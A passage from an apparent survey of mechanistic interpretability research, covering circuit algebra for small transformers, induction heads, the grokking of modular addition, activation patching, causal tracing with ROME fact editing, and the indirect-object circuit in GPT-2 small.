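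The neurons with the most evidence were ones the researchers had chosen partly because they looked understandable. This is a reasonable way to show that understandable circuits exist, but it gives little evidence of how common they are. Much of the checking also relied on people judging what images showed. *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* (2022) fairly credits the Circuits articles with a promising template and "strong visual intuition" for how simple features combine into complex ones, which is weaker than proof.

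The ten curve neurons left gaps in the range of orientations, which the team partly explained by other neurons that respond to curves in two orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and found more curve detectors that filled gaps. Researchers had missed them because they did not correspond to single neurons.

Scale was the other obvious limit. Olah told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. Olah hoped that recurring patterns would make larger networks easier to understand, but *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (2024) concluded that researchers would need to automate the search for both features and circuits.

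### Where the name came from

*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Olah, who introduced it publicly in the Circuits thread. Most interpretability research on images at the time used saliency maps, and Olah wanted a name that set circuit analysis apart from them. The credits of *Zoom In* already described Olah's attempts, starting in 2018, to understand "the mechanistic implementations of neurons in terms of their weights".

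The name fitted image research better than language research. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying neurons, probes and attention inside language models since about 2016, and had held their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, since 2018. When members of the Circuits team moved to the AI company Anthropic and turned to transformers in 2021, they entered a field that already had its own methods and disputes. Many of those who followed them came from outside NLP, often because they feared that advanced AI could threaten human survival. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed publishing because the findings might help make AI more capable. Many NLP researchers didn't know this work existed.

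When the two groups began to meet at conferences, NLP researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing probes and ignoring about five years of earlier work. It was also hard to separate mechanistic work from other interpretability research on technical grounds. A popular 2022 guide counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the model-editing paper it credited with the technique. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that the label had acquired four meanings: research on causal mechanisms inside a network, any study of a network's internals, work by the newer community, and interpretability research in general. They think NLP researchers increasingly adopted it because that was where the students, grants and attention were. By contrast, *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a later survey, describes the term as not yet widely adopted in academia.

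Some researchers have proposed a much stricter definition of mechanistic interpretability, requiring a complete causal path from a model's inputs to its outputs. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that this would exclude most early mechanistic research. It would exclude the curve-detector work, which explains only the path from the pixels to a point partway through the network.

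## Full reverse engineering of small transformers, 2021 to 2023

At Anthropic, the former Circuits researchers looked for transformers small enough to explain from input to output. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues removed the MLP layers, which they had struggled to understand, and studied models with at most two layers of attention heads. They also ignored the rescaling step and the constants, and considered these omissions minor simplifications.

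### A transformer as a sum of paths

Without MLPs, most of a one-layer transformer is matrix multiplication. Let t_i stand for the token at position i, written as a list with a 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix E turns this list into the start of the residual stream, E·t_i. Each head has four matrices. Q and K produce its queries and keys, V produces its values, and O writes the result back to the stream. A final matrix U converts the stream into logits. If a head at position i gives position j the weight A_ij, the logits at position i are

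U·E·t_i + the sum, over all heads and all positions j up to i, of A_ij · (U·O·V·E)·t_j

Each term is a path from a token to the output. The first path skips the heads, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other path goes through one head. Because the output is the sum of these paths, researchers can study them one at a time.

The algebra also splits each head into two parts, each a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary:

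QK circuit = Eᵀ·Qᵀ·K·E

OV circuit = U·O·V·E

Eᵀ is E with its rows and columns swapped. Each entry in the QK circuit is the attention score for a pair of tokens, and softmax turns these scores into the weights A_ij. The QK circuit therefore determines where the head attends. An entry in the OV circuit shows how much attending to one token raises or lowers the logit of another, so this circuit determines what the head does with the token it attends to.

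For example, a head can help complete "keep … in mind" by attending from "in" back to "keep" and raising the logit of "mind". If the same head also completes "keep … at bay", attending to "keep" must also raise the logit of "bay". But the OV circuit's output depends only on the token the head attends to, so the head also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in the weights. The matrices show why the model makes these errors, which a list of its mistakes would not.

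With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues said they understood the one-layer model as one might understand a large database, knowing how it works without being able to keep all its contents in mind. By a summary measure of the OV circuits, 10 of the 12 heads in one model were mainly copying, meaning that they made a token more likely after attending to it.

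### How two heads continue a repeated sequence

In a two-layer model, heads in the second layer read streams that heads in the first layer have already changed. Elhage and colleagues call this composition. It makes induction heads possible. An induction head continues repeated sequences, so if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely the next time A appears.

Suppose the text so far is "A B C A". In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward. In the second layer, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A, and its keys from what the first head copied:

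| Position | Token | Copied from the previous position | Match with the query for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Nothing | No |
| 2 | B | A | Yes |
| 3 | C | B | No |
| 4 | A | C | No |

The induction head therefore attends to position 2. Its OV circuit copies the token there, which raises the logit of B. If the keys came from the tokens themselves, the query for A would match position 1 and the head would copy A instead.

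The algebra shows the same thing. With small numbers marking the layer, the attention score from position i to position j contains the term

t_iᵀ · (Eᵀ·Q₂ᵀ·K₂·O₁·V₁·E) · t_(j−1)

If the matrix in brackets has large values where a token is paired with itself, the score is high when the token before position j is the same as the current token. The theory therefore predicts that this matrix matches tokens to themselves and that the head's OV circuit copies. Elhage and colleagues checked both predictions with eigenvalues, which are mostly positive in a matrix that tends to map tokens to themselves. The induction heads scored near the maximum on both. The researchers had picked these heads for their strong connection to the first layer, but a strong connection doesn't necessarily match tokens to themselves, so the check could have failed.

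They also ran the model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times, where knowledge of ordinary text doesn't help. The induction heads still attended to the right places, which rules out the explanation that they rely on common phrases.

The example also clarifies the earlier dispute over attention weights. A map of the induction head's attention correctly shows which token the head copies, but not that the head depends on the previous-token head. The previous-token head's own map looks trivial because it shows only attention to the token one position back.

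The first description of the model was incomplete because a bug in the team's software had hidden some of the composition. The corrected diagram showed that two of the induction heads relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens, as well as on the previous-token head. Even in a two-layer model without MLPs, finding the main mechanism was easier than showing that nothing else contributed.

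### Six arguments about large models

In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most of it, even in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much a model's average loss fell between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a drop of 0.4 means that the model typically gave the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the later position.

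The team couldn't read induction heads from the weights of models with MLPs, so they defined them by behaviour. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head attends to the token that came next last time and raises its logit. Olsson and colleagues studied 34 models, made six arguments and graded the evidence from each. These are the grades for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

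| Argument | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both appear at the same point in training | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
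| Some of the heads also do more abstract tasks | No grade | No grade | Plausibility |
| The known mechanism should help in-context learning | Weak, mechanistic | No grade | No grade |
| Large models resemble small ones | No grade | No grade | Analogy |

The argument from timing applies to models of every size. In models with more than one layer, the score rose abruptly from below 0.15 to about 0.4 after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and induction heads formed in the same window. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, a model became better at finishing the name "Dursleys", which it had already seen, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" had come before "Dursley". Induction heads would cause both changes. But Olsson and colleagues pointed out that the model might have gained a general ability to combine heads then, which would produce induction heads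 and other mechanisms at the same time.

To test the link between induction heads and in-context learning with more than timing, the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include part of the previous token's key. This let a single layer form induction heads, which normally takes two. One-layer models then showed the jump in in-context learning for the first time, and deeper models showed it earlier. In small models without MLPs, ablations indicated that induction heads were responsible for almost all in-context learning. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLPs, because removing a head also disrupts whatever the MLPs do with its output.

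For large models, the team's evidence was mostly examples. In a 40-layer model, one induction head attended to matching words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. Another was tested on invented lines such as "June grape: 1", in which the number depended on whether the first word was a month or a colour and whether the second was an animal or a fruit. It put about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination of categories. These heads clearly do more than copy exact sequences, but a few tasks aren't enough to determine what share of in-context learning they account for.

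Defining induction heads by behaviour also means that two heads could pass the same random-token test while using different algorithms. In OpenAI's GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a different method, in which an early head finds the previous A and copies its position number to the current token, and the induction head then shifts that number forward by one to find B.

### What later studies found

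Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt, such as several countries paired with their capitals. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) looked for the attention heads responsible for this in GPT-J, an open language model. Several heads with a large causal effect attended to the example answers, as induction heads might, but did not show the induction pattern on random repeated tokens.

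*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt averaged a head's output over many prompts for one task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled example answers, and measured how much more probable the right answer became. The top 2 percent of heads of each kind hardly overlapped. However, function-vector heads also tended to score well as induction heads, so ablating one kind could remove some of the other.

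When Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads without accounting for their overlap with function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy fell more than when they ablated random heads. When they spared the top function-vector heads, ablating induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads in models above a billion parameters. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. Some of the effect that earlier ablation studies attributed to induction heads therefore probably came from function-vector heads.

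The results depended even more on how in-context learning was measured. Olsson and colleagues had used the gap in loss between early and late tokens. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference was less clear in larger models. The 2022 hypothesis therefore holds up better for in-context learning as Olsson and colleagues measured it than for few-shot learning. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in models that gain layers during training or reuse the same layers. Function-vector heads mattered more for few-shot tasks, while induction heads mattered more for predicting later tokens once enough heads were ablated.

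Yin and Steinhardt also followed heads through the training of seven models. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads had first behaved like induction heads, but none changed the other way. They suggest that learning induction may help models develop the function-vector mechanism. Ablating heads in a finished model can't test this, so they propose removing induction heads during training.

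Even copying depends on more than attention heads. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) ablated the top induction head in eight small open models and found that they became worse at copying from the context. Ablating the MLP in the same layer reduced copying as much or more. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head.

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that a simple equation using batch size and context length predicts when induction heads form during training, regardless of model size. Their formation also depends on how often and how reliably pairs of tokens recur in the data. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, proved that the training of a simplified two-layer transformer stays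 within 19 dimensions of the model's parameter space. In their experiments, three of these dimensions accounted for the emergence of the induction head.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, reverse engineered a transformer that did have an MLP. They trained a one-layer model with four heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The model trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It quickly memorised these but failed on the rest until, after about 10,000 passes through the training data, it suddenly learned to answer almost all of them. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

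The team found that the model represents each number as an angle. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), and the attention heads and MLP combine these according to two identities:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

For every possible answer c, the last matrices then compute

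cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))·sin(wc)

This is greatest, at 1, when c is the right answer.

Take the sum of 8 and 6 on a clock face, where addition is modulo 12. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 becomes 240 degrees and 6 becomes 180. The first identity gives (−0.5)(−1) − (−0.87)(0) = 0.5, and the second gives (−0.87)(−1) + (−0.5)(0) = 0.87. These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, which is 2 o'clock. In the last step, the answer 2 scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1.

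With 113 numbers on a circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, so the model uses five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Each arranges the numbers in a different order around the circle. At frequency 14, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. When all five scores are added with equal weight, the right answer gets 5 and the answer that is 8 too high gets about 1.4.

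### Testing the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues first looked for the waves in the weights and activations. In 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in activity. The matrix from the neurons to the logits had almost nothing in it except ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency. They then edited the model to fit their description and measured the loss:

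| Edit | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with their formulas | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activity that are waves in a + b | 0.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

Removing the ten directions made the model worse than uniform guessing. Some of the other edits improved it, which suggests that they removed mostly noise. This evidence is much stronger than the evidence for curve detectors, because the account runs from input to output and the team could check it on every possible input. The account is still approximate, since 79 neurons fit the formulas less well.

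The team then used the algorithm to study training. Restricted loss is the model's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its logits. It falls as the trigonometric algorithm becomes able to solve the task by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs without those frequencies, and it rises as the model stops relying on memory. Together they divided training into three phases:

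| Phase | Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | The model learned the training pairs without using the key frequencies |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while accuracy on new pairs stayed low |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised solution faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

The sudden jump therefore came after thousands of passes of gradual change. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training penalty that shrinks the weights and so favours the more compact solution. Without it or a similar penalty, their models never generalised. But the two measures rely on the frequencies of the finished model, and the team could not predict when a jump would happen. According to *Clustering and Alignment* (2024), researchers still could not explain how training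 produces such algorithms as clearly as they could explain the algorithms themselves.

### The Clock and the Pizza

Nanda and colleagues found broadly similar results with other primes and numbers of layers, which seemed to fit the Circuits team's idea that different networks learn the same things. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed that this idea was only partly true. They trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard one-layer transformer learned the algorithm that Nanda's team had found, which they called the Clock, but a version that always attended equally to every token learned a different one, which they called the Pizza.

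Both algorithms place the numbers on a circle. The Clock needs to multiply values that depend on a and b, which attention makes possible, while the Pizza averages the two points. On a clock face, the midpoint of 8 and 6 lies at 210 degrees and the midpoint of 1 and 1 at 30 degrees. Both pairs add up to 2 modulo 12, and both midpoints lie on the same line through the centre. Every answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU neurons because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

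The Pizza fails when the two numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 10 and 4 is the centre of the circle, and so is that of 9 and 3, although the sums are 2 and 0. The score for an answer c shows the same weakness:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as a and b approach opposite points on a circle. Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. When Zhong and colleagues restricted the Pizza network to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and the failures occurred at particular differences between a and b, as the formula predicts. For each of the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent.

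Ablation may not distinguish the two algorithms. In one edit, Nanda's team kept only the waves in a + b, which improved the model. A Pizza network should pass this test too, because the edit averages over all pairs with the same sum, which turns the extra factor into a constant and leaves the Clock's formula. The test shows that the waves in a + b are enough to produce the right answer, but not which algorithm produced them. Better evidence that Nanda's model used the Clock is that the Clock's formula, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95 percent of the variation in the model's unedited logits.

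Zhong and colleagues then varied how much the attention weights could depend on the input. The networks mostly learned the Clock when this dependence was above a threshold and mostly the Pizza when it was below. The threshold was higher in wider networks, perhaps because width helps the MLP more than it helps attention. Some networks may use both algorithms at once, on different circles.

Many other networks used neither in a clean form. Among networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out pairs, only 34 percent of those with one layer arranged the numbers in circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers. The test for a circle was strict, and many of these networks had restricted attention, so the figures don't apply to ordinary transformers. The team left the non-circular solutions for later work, so most of the successful networks in their experiments remained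 unexplained.

### Why complete accounts stayed small

Modular addition was unusually well suited to full reverse engineering. Researchers could test every input, they already knew the mathematics that a solution might use, and one circuit performed the whole computation. Nanda and colleagues still needed a lot of manual work, and their measures apply only to this task. A language model has far too many possible inputs to check, and it runs many circuits at once. A researcher who explains one of them can't easily tell whether something unexamined also contributes.

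The algebra of paths also fails for transformers with MLPs, because functions such as ReLU prevent researchers from multiplying the matrices through them. MLPs hold about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and many attention heads take MLP outputs as input, so Elhage and colleagues estimated that attention-only analysis could explain less than a third of the parameters. The MLP in the addition network was readable because most of its neurons followed a single frequency, but typical neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features. Researchers studying real language models therefore began with one narrow behaviour and searched for the components that produced it.

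## Activation patching and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2, 2020 to 2023

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed activation patching into a standard experiment, in which they changed an activation partway through a model's run and saw how the output changed. They could do this with full language models, which they could not explain by multiplying the weights together as they had done with attention-only models. They used activation patching to look for stored facts and to propose a circuit for a grammatical task in GPT-2.

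### Causal mediation analysis

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took the method in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* from research on medical treatments. If a drug gives some patients a headache, and the aspirin they take for it also affects their illness, mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the aspirin from the drug's other effects. In a language model, a change of wording corresponds to the drug, and a neuron or attention head to the aspirin.

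Vig and colleagues studied gender bias. In one example, a model read "The nurse said that" and gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the ratio rose to 13.1. To find out how much of this change passed through a particular component, they mixed the two runs. If y is the ratio, then

total effect = y(man) / y(nurse) − 1

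indirect effect = y(nurse, with the component set as for "man") / y(nurse) − 1

direct effect = y(man, with the component held as for "nurse") / y(nurse) − 1

The total effect here is about 93. The indirect effect is the part that reaches the output through the chosen component, and the direct effect is the part that bypasses it.

The team also used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", in which the pronoun could refer to either person. In GPT-2 small, 10 of the 144 attention heads together had as large an indirect effect as all 144. A model with random weights showed no similar pattern. These results give causal evidence about where gender information affects the output, but little about what the ten heads compute.

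### Three runs and a measured effect

Activation patching applies the logic of the indirect effect to any behaviour. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Eiffel Tower is in", and the researcher stores its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in", and the researcher records its output.
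3. In the patched run, the model reads "The Colosseum is in" again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the stored one.

If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer. Researchers often measure this with the logit difference (LD) between the two answers:

effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

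If the logit difference were 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and −2 in the patched run, the effect would be 2/8, or 0.25, meaning the patch restored a quarter of the difference between the clean and corrupted runs. Researchers repeat the patched run for each component they want to test and compare the effects.

The result of activation patching depends on what differs between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them can find components that process who the person is, but it misses components that make the model answer with a country, because the answer to both prompts is a country.

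### Restoring and corrupting

Researchers can copy activations in either direction. Copying from the clean run into the corrupted one restores a component and tests whether its activation is enough to bring the behaviour back. Copying from the corrupted run into the clean one corrupts the component and tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Restoring works better when either of two components is enough, as in the earlier max network, and corrupting works better when the output needs both.

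Restoring a late component can also restore the results of earlier computation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* describes an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron detects both words and raises the logit of "Prize". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the answer. Restoring the head alone does not bring the answer back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron alone does, because its stored activation already reflects the earlier parts' computation. A large restoring effect therefore shows that a component carries enough information for the answer, but other components may have worked the answer out.

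Corrupting is closely related to ablation, and the kinds of ablation differ in what the researcher puts in place of the original activation:

| Kind of ablation | Replacement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Zero has no special meaning, and later components may rely on the usual level of activity |
| Mean | The average over a set of inputs | The average keeps whatever the inputs have in common, and no real input may produce it |
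| Resample | The activation from another prompt | The result covers only what differs between the prompts |

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching between prompts in most situations. This lets researchers vary one property while holding the others fixed, and it tends to keep activations closer to those the model normally produces.

### Tracing a fact and editing it

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to investigate where the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL recalls facts. They called their version causal tracing. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", whose answer is "Seattle". They then added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", instead of choosing a second prompt. With the noise, the model usually failed to produce the answer. They then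 restored the original activations at one token and layer at a time.

Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject, in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token the MLPs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The last layers at the end of the prompt also had a strong effect, as expected just before the model answers. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers recall what the model has learned about the subject, and that attention later copies this to the end of the prompt.

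They tested the proposal by changing weights. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP as a memory that returns a value vector when it receives a key vector. The key k is the MLP's average hidden activation at the end of the subject's name. To get the value v, the method searches for an MLP output that makes the model give a new answer. It then changes the matrix so that it returns v for k, while disturbing other memories as little as possible:

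new W = W + Λ·(C⁻¹·k)ᵀ

C summarises the keys that the layer produces on Wikipedia text, and Λ is proportional to the gap between v and the value that W returns before the edit. After the team inserted the false fact that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also described Curie as a physician in differently worded texts. Across 7,500 false facts, the model preferred the new answer almost always on the original prompt and 96.4 percent of the time on rephrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it preferred the correct answer 75.4 percent of the time, compared with 78.1 percent before the edits. Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and in the middle layers, which Meng and colleagues took as confirmation of their tracing results.

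The location is less sharp than it first appeared. Zhang and Nanda compared corrupting the subject with noise to swapping it for a similar one, and found that noise made the peak in the MLPs of GPT-2 XL two to five times as high. Meng and colleagues had also restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once. With windows of five layers, the peak was 1.75 times as high as the sum of the five single-layer effects. Layers may work together in ways that a single-layer patch misses, but in that case the result applies to the whole window rather than to its central layer.

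In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues compared tracing and editing fact by fact, whereas Meng and colleagues had compared averages. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Tracing placed many of these facts in layers outside the range that existing methods edited. If tracing shows where to edit, editing a layer should work best for the facts that tracing locates there.

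Edits did not work better at layers where tracing had found larger effects. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 percent. ROME's average scores were above 96 percent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But the relationship was also weak when Hase and colleagues used other editing methods, measured success on rephrased prompts, or tried to erase or strengthen facts instead of replacing them. Tracing helped most when they trained the model to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task designed to resemble tracing, but even there it explained only about 3 percent more of the variation.

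This refutes the assumption that tracing a fact shows which layer to edit, and it makes a successful edit poor evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. Tracing may still correctly describe which activations carry the information during a run, and Hase and colleagues still think it helped reveal the role of MLPs at the end of the subject's name. They suggest that a change in one layer can override what the model gathers in others, because information accumulates across layers. Their evidence covers short English statements of fact in models of up to 6 billion parameters.

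According to *Weight Patching* (2026), activation patching finds where information takes effect during a run, such as a point that collects or routes it. The parameters that are the source of that information may be elsewhere in the model.

### The indirect-object task

Causal tracing located one step of a process. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, tried to follow a whole behaviour from the input to the answer. They worked mainly at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and chose a task called indirect object identification. One of their examples is

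"When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"

Here "Mary", the indirect object, should come next. A simple algorithm gives this answer. It finds all the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains.

GPT-2 small gave a higher probability to the indirect object than to the subject in 99.3 percent of 100,000 such sentences. The average logit difference was 3.56, which corresponds to "Mary" being about 35 times as probable as "John". The sentences used both orders of the first two names, so the model could not have done this well by always predicting the first name.

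A good score doesn't show that the model uses the algorithm. To find out, Wang and colleagues needed to know which heads affected which others. Ordinary patching can't show this, because a change to one head affects everything after it. They therefore developed path patching, which tests the connection from a sender to a receiver:

1. Run the original sentence and a version with three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to", and store both sets of activations.
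2. Run the original sentence again, but give the sender its activation from the other version. Hold all the other heads at their original values and let the MLPs recalculate.
3. Record what the receiver would now take in.
4. Run the original sentence once more, change only the receiver's input to the recorded value, let everything after it recalculate, and measure the logit difference.

In the second step, the change cannot pass through another head, so it reaches the receiver either directly or through MLPs. The receiver can be a head's queries, keys or values, or the final residual stream, from which the model computes its logits.

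### From the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues started with the logits and worked backwards. Cutting the direct paths to the logits from heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, which they called name mover heads, lowered the logit difference most. The numbers give the layer and then the head, both counted from zero. At the last word, "to", these heads placed an average of 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. To test whether the heads copied what they attended to, the team passed names through each head's value and output matrices and on to the logits. The same name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

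Cutting the direct paths from heads 10.7 and 11.10 raised the logit difference. These heads, called negative name movers, also attend to names but lower the names' logits. Wang and colleagues speculated that they help the model avoid overconfident mistakes.

The team then asked why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John". Path patching pointed to four heads that change the name movers' queries. These heads attend from "to" to the second "John", and patching them made the name movers attend more to the first "John". The team called them S-inhibition heads, where S stands for "subject".

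An S-inhibition head could pass on the name "John", the position of the first "John", or both. To separate the two signals, Wang and colleagues built sentences that kept one signal and changed the other, and copied the S-inhibition heads' outputs from them into the original run. The table gives the resulting logit differences:

| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
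|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Let P be 1 for the original position signal and −1 for the reversed one, and let N be 1, 0 or −1 for the original, unrelated and reversed name signals. The results roughly fit

logit difference = 2.31·P + 0.99·N

with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference. Position therefore matters more than the name itself. When both signals are reversed, the name movers copy "John". This is stronger evidence than an ablation, because the team showed what information the heads send and could turn the answer round by reversing it.

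One step earlier in the circuit, four heads at the second "John" supply the S-inhibition heads' values. Two of them, the duplicate token heads, attend to the first "John". The other two attend to "went", the word after it, and behave like induction heads in tests on random repeated tokens. In those tests, an induction head raises the logit of the token it attends to, but here its output helps indicate the position of the first "John". The team then searched for heads that affect the induction heads' keys and found two previous-token heads, which copy "John" forward to "went". Three more heads, with less tidy attention patterns, affected the S-inhibition heads' keys.

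The table gives all 26 heads, with the classes in the order in which the study found them:

| Class | Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | "to" | Turn the name movers away from "John" |
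| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Second "John" | Attend to the first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Second "John" | Attend to "went" |
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | Copy "John" forward by one position |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | "to" | Contribute more when the name movers are missing |

The evidence is stronger for some classes of heads than for others. Wang and colleagues tested the name movers' weights and the content of the S-inhibition signals. For the duplicate token heads, they relied largely on attention patterns and acknowledged not checking whether the weights match identical tokens or copy positions. They did confirm that the position signal comes from the duplicate token and induction heads. Reversing the signal in those heads' outputs produced at least 88 percent of the drop in logit difference caused by reversing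 it in the S-inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name but not its position had less than 8 percent of that effect.

Simpler experiments would have missed much of this circuit. Zhang and Nanda patched one head's output at a time after changing the second "John" to "Mary". Measuring the effect by logit difference, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they changed the first two names instead, they found all three name movers with almost every variant of the method.

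The choice of measure also affected the results. In the corrupted run, the probability of the original indirect object was already down to 0.03, so patching a harmful head could lower it by at most 0.03. Measuring probability failed to detect head 11.10, which the logit difference revealed. Corrupting the input with noise left the name movers' attention split between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21, as if the noise had broken the mechanism and not just removed the information. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words instead of adding noise, and measuring the logit difference.

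### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three numerical tests of the circuit, because tracing important heads doesn't show that the collection is right. They let M be the whole model, C the circuit and F the average logit difference. To run the circuit alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences that used the same template but three unrelated names. These averages keep information about the grammar and which words are names, but not about which names they are or whether one appears twice.

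Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The circuit's score differed by 0.46 from the full model's score, F(M), which was 3.56. The circuit therefore kept 87 percent of the model's performance with only 1.1 percent of all combinations of attention head and token position.

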